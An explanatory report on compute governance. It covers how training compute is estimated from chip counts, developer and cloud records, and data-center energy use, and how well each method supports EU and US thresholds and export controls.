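The compute needed to reach a given score can fall quickly, as recent large models show. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about the same ECI score as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier and took an estimated seven times as much compute. That is a fall of about 15× a year, close to the median of 16× that Scher found for catching up, though the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores slightly higher than Grok 4 with about a fiftieth of the compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 3% below the European threshold, so any training that the estimate leaves out could put it above.

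### Whether developers with more chips have better models

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of developers' chip stocks with the quality of their models, but Epoch AI's data allow a rough one. The table pairs the chips each developer had in use at the end of 2025 with its best ECI score by the end of April 2026. The scores are from a later date because developers need the chips before they can train models on them.

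| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Best model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Muse Spark | 154.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Grok 4.20 | 154.3 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of DeepMind and Anthropic, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. Five developers ranked at random would match at least this well about 4% of the time. But the four developers other than OpenAI have scores within about 2 points of each other, which is less than two months of progress, and each score has an uncertainty interval roughly 10 points wide, so the order of those four could easily be luck.

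A larger difference in resources gives a clearer result. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. By the end of April 2026, Z.ai's best model, GLM-5.1, scored 150.7, about five months of progress behind Claude Opus 4.7. Spending therefore predicted which company would be ahead, but the lead was only months despite the more than tenfold difference in spending.

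Chip stocks are a poor predictor of which company does the largest training run. SpaceXAI probably had the fewest chips of the five at the end of 2025, yet its Grok 4 is the largest known run. Training Grok 4 in 90 days at 40% utilization would take about 162,500 H100s, equal to a quarter of the company's chips at the end of 2025. Training GPT-5 the same way would take 21,500, or about 1% of OpenAI's. Both companies had fewer chips when they trained these models, so the real shares were higher. Despite the extra compute, evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

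The link between hardware and training compute is stronger across several years and many developers. Epoch AI found that the compute used for leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2018. Each year, the number of chips grew 1.7-fold, the speed of each chip 1.4-fold and the length of runs 1.5-fold, so a raw chip count would capture only about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The total speed of a cluster is a better measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. Multiplying this by the growth in the length of runs gives 3.9-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the observed rate. But this match between industry-wide trends may not reveal much about any one company.

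Other evidence links model quality to training compute rather than to chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* analyzes 809 models and finds that compute explains 32% of the variation in their MMLU-Pro scores. At the frontier the figure is 80% to 90%, which strongly supports using compute to judge the leaders. However, the frontier figure relies heavily on comparing Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, and the data end in March 2025, before GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less compute.

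The same study finds that one developer's models can differ greatly in efficiency. After adjusting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The study estimates that 41 times as much compute would raise a score from 50% to 78%. The 41-fold gap probably overstates differences in general ability, because it includes the effects of specialization and test noise. Even so, it is larger than the 16-fold difference between companies A and B, and is in addition to that difference.

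### The upper limit

A count's one great strength is that a fleet can't do more arithmetic than its peak speed allows. The table gives the number of H100s an owner needs to reach each threshold. The "minimum" columns assume every chip runs at its full 8-bit speed without a pause, which no real run achieves. The "typical" columns assume 40% of the 16-bit peak.

| Length of run | 10^25, minimum | 10^25, typical | 10^26, minimum | 10^26, typical |
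|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 650 | 3,250 | 6,500 | 32,500 |
| 270 days | 217 | 1,080 | 2,170 | 10,800 |
| One year | 160 | 800 | 1,600 | 8,000 |

A university with 100 H100s and no other chips therefore can't train a 10^25 FLOP model within a year, however good its engineers are and whatever utilization they achieve. But this limit doesn't rule out adapting an open-weight model or training a biological one.

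The limit rises with the length of the run. Epoch AI found that leading developers' runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year, and estimates that running for more than about nine months makes little economic sense. A developer who starts later can use better methods and chips, and may overtake one who started early. If methods and chips improve at a combined rate *g* and the developer fixes both at the start, a run of length *D* that ends on a given date has

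> effective compute ∝ *D* × e^(−*gD*)

which is largest when *D* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that methods improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold for the same money. Then *g* = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

A country that can't buy better chips has less reason to wait before starting a training run. If methods improve 3-fold a year (*g* = ln 3), its best run lasts about 11 months, and if they improve only 2-fold, about 17 months. A regulator who assumed 90 days would badly underestimate the length of such a run. Epoch AI thinks that developers can add new chips during a run, so a count that was correct at the start can become too low.

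If chips are counted by owner, renting removes any limit on how far wrong the count can be. At $2 per GPU-hour, a company that owns no chips could rent 3,250 H100s for 90 days for about $14 million and reach 10^25 FLOP. A 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $140 million.

Uncounted chips are the hardest problem for a government that wants to rule out a secret training run. If a census found 99.8% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the missing 0.2% would be 40,000, enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Barnett also argues that a government could track a large share of the world's chips and still miss enough for a large training run. Public data are far less complete than that census. Pilz and Rahman estimate that their dataset covered 10% to 20% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in March 2025, so a company's absence from it is weak evidence that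 the company has no large cluster.

### Rankings that survive the errors

Large errors matter less when one owner has ten or a hundred times as many chips as another. If each owner's training compute is uncertain by the factor of 14 calculated above, with independent, lognormal errors, an owner with 1.5 times as many chips as another has a 64% chance of doing the larger training run. The chance rises to 84% with three times as many chips and 98% with ten times as many. A chip count can therefore distinguish OpenAI from a start-up with a few thousand GPUs, but it can't reliably rank OpenAI against DeepMind.

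These odds apply to training compute, not to the quality of the models. They also assume both owners are trying to train a large model. A cloud company with 200,000 chips and no AI researchers would rank above nearly every AI developer by chip count.

### False alarms and misses

Consider a rule that flags anyone who owns at least 32,500 H100s as likely to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP:

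| Case | Flagged? | Exceeds 10^26 FLOP? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | yes | yes | correct |
| Company B | yes | no | false alarm |
| Cloud company that rents out all its chips | yes | no | false alarm |
| Its customer, which owns no chips and trains a 2×10^26 FLOP model | no | yes | miss |
| Owner of 12,000 H100s, training for 270 days at 40% utilization | no | yes | miss |
| University with 100 H100s | no | no | correct |

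A chip count would often raise false alarms, because most of the world's chips at the end of 2025 were not being used for training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running then could have supported between 370 and 490 such runs at once. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above that level and projected about 30 notable ones by the start of 2027.

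A regulator could catch most developers who use fewer chips for longer by lowering the cutoff to 1,600 H100s, the minimum for a one-year run. That would flag many more harmless owners and still miss developers who rent their chips.

A rule can also miss a model because the compute needed to train it has fallen. Suppose that in August 2025 a government had decided that any model as capable as GPT-5 was dangerous, and had started monitoring everyone with at least 20,000 H100s, slightly fewer than GPT-5 needed at the baseline. By the following April, less than nine months later, about 3,150 H100s could have trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 90 days, so the cutoff would have been six times too high.

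### Export control and individual runs

Export controls can work without anyone knowing what a buyer does with each chip. If a country gets half as many chips and uses them the same way, it can do half as much training and inference, whatever its utilization rate.

Errors also partly cancel when a government adds up the training compute of many companies. If 20 companies were the same size and had equally large, independent errors, their total would usually be within about a third of its expected value, even though the figure for any one company is uncertain by a factor of 14. An error shared by all the companies, such as a wrong assumption about average utilization, would not cancel.

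IAPS puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%. Even a fairly large error in either figure would leave the United States ahead. IAPS also disputes the argument that scarcity helps Chinese companies by making them more efficient. If having fewer chips were an advantage overall, it writes, countries would put tariffs on chip imports and companies would sell the chips they have.

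However, buyers can respond to a shortage by using their chips differently. If company B lost 90% of its chips, put the remaining 10,000 into one run and matched company A's MFU and goodput, it would reach 2.9×10^25 FLOP, three times what it managed with 100,000. It would have no chips left for experiments or customers during the run. Export controls may therefore do more to limit how many models a company can develop and how many people it can serve than to prevent any single run.

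DeepSeek illustrates both effects. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from DeepSeek-V3 that export controls can't completely stop a country from developing near-frontier models. But it quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money.

Identifying a particular training run is much harder, because the same chips can do very different work. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, so each run would exceed the European threshold but not reach the American one. If Microsoft instead used all the same chips to train one model, it could use about 1.5×10^27 FLOP, fifteen times the American threshold.

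The international agreement that Barnett discusses would use cluster size mainly to decide which clusters to monitor. Governments would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centers, then separately monitor the hardware to check what it was training.

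## Estimating training compute from developer and cloud records

Developers know how many chips they used for a run and how much data they trained on, so their records can replace most of the guesses in a chip count. There are two standard ways to estimate training compute from these records. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give formulas for both, because developers must work out themselves whether a model passes the European threshold.

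### Counting from the hardware or from the model

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by time, peak throughput and utilization. Outsiders attempt the same calculation, but here the inputs come from the developer. The number of chips multiplied by time gives *chip-hours*. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

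Utilization is the weak point of the estimate, even for a developer. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which is more than Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 and almost three times Beam's average of 18%. If Reflection had assumed 50% for Beam's pre-training, it would have calculated 1.3×10^25 FLOP, about four times the true figure and above the European threshold.

The model method ignores the hardware:

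> training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The six is the same number of operations per weight that goes into MFU. A developer knows the other two inputs almost exactly, and outsiders can sometimes find them in a technical report. (Many sources call the weights "parameters".)

The formula is meant for *dense* models, in which every weight processes every token. For a mixture-of-experts model such as Beam, the developer has to count only the weights active for each token. Using all 501 billion of Beam's weights would give 7.2×10^25 FLOP, 21 times too high.

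Long documents cause a smaller error. A Transformer relates each token to the ones before it, and the formula leaves out that work. As a share of the rest, it comes to roughly

> context length ÷ (12 × width)

where context length is the number of tokens in a sequence and width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, which Meta used for most of the pre-training, the missing work is about 4%. At 131,072 tokens it is 67%.

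A footnote in the Commission's guidelines seems to contain a mistake. It says the formula is safe to use if the number of weights is much larger than a twelfth of the context length, a test that practically every language model would pass. The paper it cites for the formula, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), uses the model's width instead of the number of weights.

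The formula is even less accurate for reinforcement learning. Generating an attempt takes two operations per weight for each token, because the model only makes predictions. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on one of them. For each token in that attempt, generation has taken 20 operations per weight and training 6, so the usual formula would miss more than three quarters of the computation. Outsiders rarely know how many attempts a developer discarded. The hardware method works better, as long as the developer records chip-hours and utilization separately for each stage.

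### Checking Llama 3.1 both ways

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the model method, that took

6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13 ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

Meta also published the number of GPU-hours, 30.84 million on H100s. At their full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed

3.084×10^7 × 3,600 × 9.89×10^14 ≈ 1.1×10^26 FLOP

in that time. Dividing the first result by the second gives an overall utilization of about 35%. This is believable, because Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% while training was running, and a goodput between 80% and 91% would explain the whole difference.

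The two methods share no inputs, so a serious error in either should produce an implausible utilization figure. If Meta had misplaced a decimal point and reported 1.56 trillion tokens, the calculated utilization would have been 3.5%. If it had left out half of the GPU-hours, the figure would have been 69%, far above what developers report for large runs.

The Commission's guidelines estimate the training compute of eight unnamed small models, and one of the estimates looks wrong by this test. For "Model H", which has 1 billion weights, the Commission multiplies 370,000 H100-hours by the peak speed and an assumed 50% utilization to get 6.5×10^23 FLOP. By the model method, Model H would have needed 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. No other model on the list had more than 36 trillion, and with that many, Model H's utilization would have been only 16%. The chips may have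 run much less efficiently than the Commission assumed, or the hours may include other work, such as running a larger teacher model.

Small errors are much harder to catch because real utilization varies. Anything from 10% to 45% is plausible for a large run, so Llama's GPU-hours alone put its training compute between 1.1×10^25 and 4.9×10^25 FLOP. Even the low end is above the European threshold, but a developer with a third as many GPU-hours could claim to be on either side of it.

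### The European counting rules

As a general rule, the European Commission (2025) wants developers to count all the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. The guidelines then list what this does and doesn't cover:

| Developers should count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Training a larger model used for distillation |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data they discard | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
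| Training any existing weights that they merge or build on | Training reward models |
| | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

All operations count equally, whatever their precision. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100.

The exception for public data gives developers an odd incentive to publish their synthetic data. The Commission made the exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. But consider a developer that used 9.6×10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 2.4×10^24 for generating data, or 1.2×10^25 in total. By publishing the data, it could lower its reported total to 9.6×10^24, just below the threshold, without changing the model.

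The guidelines have no explicit rule for the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. The general rule probably covers these attempts, because they resemble private synthetic data and clearly contribute to the model's capabilities. But a developer that counted only the steps that adjust the weights would get a much lower total. Generating attempts took about 80% of the resources in Beam's reinforcement learning. Beam's total is 1.5×10^25 FLOP at the top of the range of estimates, and leaving the attempts out could bring it below the threshold.

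Developers can use either method, or another one, if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They should also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A developer that reports 8×10^24 FLOP may therefore have used anything from 5.6×10^24 to 1.04×10^25. This margin hardly matters for models far above the threshold, but Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3% below it. Because the allowed error is ten times that gap, the developer of such a model could honestly report a figure on either side of the threshold.

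By late 2026 the rules for counting training compute were much the same, but the Commission had gained the power to enforce them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), which summarises that year's amendments to the AI Act, lists no change to how developers count. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes them as the interpretation that will guide enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

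The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright; she did not list compute (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it probably can't recalculate many developers' compute figures in detail.

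The threshold is still 10^25. France and Germany were already pushing for a higher one in July 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*), and a study for the Commission's research centre by Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26. But in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). There is also no official technical standard for counting training compute. The Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

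### What cloud companies know

Developers that rent their chips leave a second set of records with the cloud company. Ansari writes that cloud companies already log chip type, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth use for billing, running their services and detecting fraud. These records supply every input to the hardware method except utilization.

Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days, or 10.8 million chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could perform 3.8×10^25 FLOP. The customer would pass the European threshold if utilization was at least 26%, but the bill wouldn't include utilization. The cloud company may be able to estimate it more closely from power use and network traffic, but it would still be an estimate.

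A cloud provider may not know whether a customer was training a model. Researchers have trained software to recognize AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity, and Ansari cites a result of 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, the software could produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs, it finds 19 of the runs but also flags 49 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work.

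Governments could require cloud companies to identify their large customers, as banks must. Under these *know-your-customer* rules, a cloud company would verify a customer's identity, real owners, key staff and stated use for the chips. Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Ansari takes the order as evidence that reporting by cloud companies is workable, but the order lasted less than 15 months. Nobody has tested how accurate such reporting is when customers try to evade it.

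Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose a way to link identity checks to compute thresholds without inspecting anyone's code or data. The cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the threshold. Sastry and colleagues also discuss requiring both cloud companies and developers to report training compute. A regulator could then compare the two reports, as a tax office compares what employers and employees declare.

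It is difficult to decide how many chip-hours should trigger a warning. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilization, but only 1.4 million at the chip's full 8-bit speed. A warning at 1.4 million hours would catch every run of that size on H100s at a single company. At $2 an hour, though, it would also flag anyone who spent $2.8 million, including customers who only run models. A warning at 7 million hours would raise fewer false alarms but would miss developers who use their chips more efficiently.

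### Owned clusters and split accounts

Google, Meta and SpaceX train models on chips they own, so no outside cloud company has billing records for those runs. Cloud records are therefore often least useful for the developers best able to do very large runs. A government could require owners of large clusters to keep the same logs, but these developers would then be reporting on themselves.

Customers can also divide their work among cloud companies. If a developer splits a run of 7 million chip-hours evenly among four companies, each records 1.75 million. A warning set at half the typical requirement, 3.5 million hours, would not go off at any of them. The developer doesn't need fast connections between the sites if it splits the work by stage. It could pre-train the model at one company, copy the weights to another for reinforcement learning, and generate synthetic data at a third.

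Catching this would require cloud companies, or a regulator, to combine records from different companies and countries. Identity checks would help match the accounts, unless the customer used separate shell companies. Resale makes matching harder, because a small cloud company that rents its chips to Microsoft may know only that Microsoft is the customer. Combining the records would also put a lot of commercially sensitive information in one place. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of such information among the risks of compute governance, and recommend excluding small-scale computing from it.

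### Relying on developers' own figures

Self-reported compute figures are probably good enough for many of the largest models. A developer that used ten times the threshold gains little by reporting eight times. The incentive to understate compute is strongest near the threshold, where a developer can escape legal duties by assuming a low utilization rate or interpreting an unclear rule in its own favor.

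A developer that lied about its training compute would have to make the lie fit its other records. To report 9×10^24 FLOP for Llama 3.1, Meta would have had to understate the number of tokens about fourfold and then explain why its chips had run at 8% utilization. Such a low figure would be suspicious but not conclusive, since Trinity Large's training reached only about 10%. An auditor could settle the matter by checking the token count against the training logs, where it equals the number of steps times the batch size in tokens, and by comparing chip-hours with cloud invoices.

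Unreported runs are harder to find. An auditor could add up the chip-hours of all reported runs and look for a gap, but the gap will be large even at an honest company. OpenAI spent less than 10% of its research computing budget on final training runs in 2024, so an auditor would have to check all the rest for hidden runs. An employee who knows about a hidden run could reveal it much more easily. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers as well as third-party evaluations.

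Six American companies agreed in 2026 to hire outside auditors, but it isn't yet clear whether the auditors will examine compute figures. If they do, the audits could confirm what those companies report, but they wouldn't cover Chinese developers or the smaller companies whose models are closest to the thresholds.

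## Measuring energy use

Outsiders can check a data center's electricity use without relying on the developer's records. Chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so a large site needs substations or power plants to supply it and rows of fans to remove the heat, and satellites can see both. With access to the site, an inspector could also put a meter on the supply cable. "Energy use" can refer to several measurements, which answer different questions:

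| Measurement | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity (the most a site can draw, in megawatts) | roughly how many chips could run there | which chips they are, and whether they are running |
| Consumption (actual use over time, in megawatt-hours) | roughly how much work the chips did | whether the work was training |
| Load pattern (changes in power from second to second) | possibly the type of work | how much computation went into a model |

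### From megawatts to chips

A chip's power rating covers only part of the power a site needs to run it. Epoch AI distinguishes between the power for the GPUs, the servers that contain them, all IT equipment (which adds network switches, for example) and the whole facility, including cooling.

The same cluster can therefore have several power figures. When SpaceX prepared to go public, it disclosed that the first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". In Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page that tracks the site, the researchers take this to mean the servers alone. They add 14% for other IT equipment, which gives 239 MW. Cooling and electrical losses would bring the total to about 335 MW, using the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for most companies. (For the biggest cloud companies it assumes 1.2.)

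OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total power capacity over several years. Epoch AI converted the figures to H100-equivalents:

| End of year | Power capacity | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 1.1 kW |

OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold in two years, but its computing power grew 17-fold because newer chips do more work per watt. A fixed limit in megawatts therefore permits more computing power over time. At these rates, 100 MW would have supported about 52,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 92,000 at the end of 2025. To keep the permitted computing power constant, a government would have had to cut the limit by about a quarter each year.

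Epoch AI calculated the number of chips from the power, using Nvidia's specifications and assumptions about which GPUs OpenAI had, so the last column isn't an independent measurement of efficiency. For 2025, its 90% interval implies 0.9 to 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent.

Individual sites also differ in how much power they use per H100-equivalent. According to Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*, Colossus 1 has 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW of IT power. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had almost the same computing power with 30% less electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that a Google site in Nebraska will grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW now to 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, which would reduce power per H100-equivalent from 1.2 to 0.44 kW.

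An operator can also fit more chips into the same power capacity. Data centers usually reserve enough power for every rack to run at full power at once. In tests of its power-management software, Nvidia cut the power reserved for a GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kW without slowing inference, which would make room for 39% more racks. Training usually draws more power than inference, so a site filled this way might have to slow down or switch off some racks for a large training run.

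### The power needed for a training run

A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. At 1.1 kW each, the run needs

32,500 × 1.1 kW ≈ 36 MW.

At 10% utilization, the training run needs four times as many chips as at 40%, and about 143 MW of power. The 1.1 kW figure reflects OpenAI's 2025 mix of chips. With the 2023 mix, the same run would need 63 MW at 40% utilization.

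Thirty-six megawatts is very little for an AI data center. Colossus 2 had 26 times as much IT power in June 2026, and the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be inside ordinary buildings. A developer with good engineers could therefore exceed the American threshold at a site too small for such a survey, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would need less than 4 MW.

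Energy consumption is a better measure than power capacity when a developer uses fewer chips for longer. A training run that draws 36 MW for 90 days uses about 77 gigawatt-hours. If the developer used 8,000 H100s for a year instead, the run would need only 9 MW of capacity but use about the same amount of energy. A rule based on energy could catch this run even if the site was well below a limit on capacity. A meter would also show when a large site was half empty.

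But an electricity bill covers everything on the site. The 77 gigawatt-hours could have gone into one model, hundreds of experiments or a chatbot. The bill also doesn't show utilization, since chips waiting for data or for each other still draw power. Small runs are easy to miss in the total. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an early open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kW, or 0.4% of the consumption of a 36 MW site.

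### Overheads and failures

Only some of a site's electricity reaches chips that are doing useful work. In figures that the press picked up in October 2026, Nvidia divides the power of a representative 100 MW site as follows:

| Use | Power |
|---|---|
| Facility overhead | 20 MW |
| Losses in the racks | 10 MW |
| Failures, restarts and checkpointing | 10 MW |
| AI work | 60 MW |

These figures are plausible, though Nvidia published them to promote software that recovers some of the lost power. With facility overhead, the site draws 1.25 times the power its racks receive, which is within the range Epoch AI assumes. Failures and checkpointing take 10 of the 70 MW left after the other losses. This is comparable to a goodput of 86%, which falls between the goodput of Beam and that of Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

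Subtracting Nvidia's 10 MW after already allowing for goodput would count the same failures twice. The 60 MW includes the power chips use to move data as well as the power they use for the model's own arithmetic.

### Checking company claims from above

To estimate a site's IT power, Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of cooling equipment in satellite images, count the units and measure their fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

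> IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. The researchers then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

This can work very well. At the Omaha site, the researchers saw seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit for the building implies about 212 MW. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It adjusted the model to fit sites with known figures, so good agreement at those sites is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.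 For Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists reports a range of about 200 to 500 MW from Epoch AI's calculations, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

Colossus 2 was a better test, because outsiders made their estimate before the company published its figures. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers there in August 2025, with about 200 MW of capacity, and concluded that they could support roughly 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX later disclosed almost exactly the same number.

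In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt-scale training cluster and said it would reach 1.5 GW by April (reported in Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*). Epoch AI disputed this on 19 January, writing that the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the cooling capacity at 350 MW. At the first cluster's 1.9 kW per GPU, the servers alone would have needed about 1,050 MW.

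On its page about the site, Epoch AI estimates that IT power on 13 January was 239 MW, the same as in October. Images from that day show one array of large cooling fans almost complete and what look like two more under construction. The GPUs could all have been there, but without more cooling they couldn't all have been running at full power.

Epoch AI estimates that the site's IT power rose to 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. The June figure relies partly on SpaceX's own disclosure, but it roughly agrees with estimates based on the cooling equipment (about 850 MW) and the power plant (about 900 MW). Including cooling and losses, the whole site probably passed 1 GW between April and June, as Epoch AI had predicted in January. But forecasts based on images can be wrong. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* forecast that the site would pass 1 GW in February.

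Images of power plants can also contradict official figures. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, although the permits offered to xAI covered only 15. A year later, campaign groups sued over the Mississippi plant that supplies Colossus 2, believing it had 33 turbines. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in images from mid-May. Some may have arrived between the counts. Turbine counts also indicate only how much power a site could generate, not how much it is using.

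Companies also sometimes exaggerate construction progress. Khazna, which is building a 100 MW data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that its steel structures were complete. A satellite image from less than three weeks earlier shows that builders hadn't finished the foundations. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the steel was only nearing completion in August.

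Satellite images are much better at tracking construction than activity, because a finished data center looks much the same whether it is busy or idle. Drones with thermal cameras can help establish when a site starts operating. Some sites are hard to assess at all, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which can house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building that size. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

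### Whether the load pattern reveals training

The chips in an ordinary training run calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that power use across the data center changed by tens of megawatts almost instantly during the training of Llama 3.1. Power use is less regular during inference. A chip draws more power while processing a prompt than while generating the answer, but different users' requests are at different stages, so the chips' power use doesn't rise and fall together.

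In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. He also warned that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Several studies have since reported error rates, though none used measurements from a real multi-GPU site.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on the power supply to a whole site. The software splits a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency, and looks for a strong rhythm that changes only gradually. The rhythm can drift because a slow server or an overheating GPU alters the length of a training step. A simpler test for one fixed frequency found 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when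 it drifted a lot. The software found at least 96% even with extreme drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a full second could cancel out a swing that repeats once a second.

The study set the false-alarm rate at 1% for each five-minute recording. A day contains 288 such recordings, so a site that did no training would trigger about three false alarms daily. Combining a day's recordings works better. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, the software still caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise the researchers found. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

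The software may perform worse at real sites than in the simulation. One simulated workload had 90% of the power available for computing, whereas a real site might divide its chips among many jobs. The software also searches only for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. A 400-billion-weight model trained on 16,384 H100s would take a calculated 5.9 seconds per step, or 0.17 cycles a second, so the software might not detect it. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer pieces of the recording.

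Other equipment with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms, since the meter detects the rhythm and not the training itself. The rhythm can also disappear for a legitimate reason, because grid operators want data centers to smooth out their power swings. Colossus 2 has batteries for this purpose, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough store of energy would erase the signal. A meter between the batteries and the servers could avoid the problem, but a government would need much more access to install one there than to read the site's main supply.

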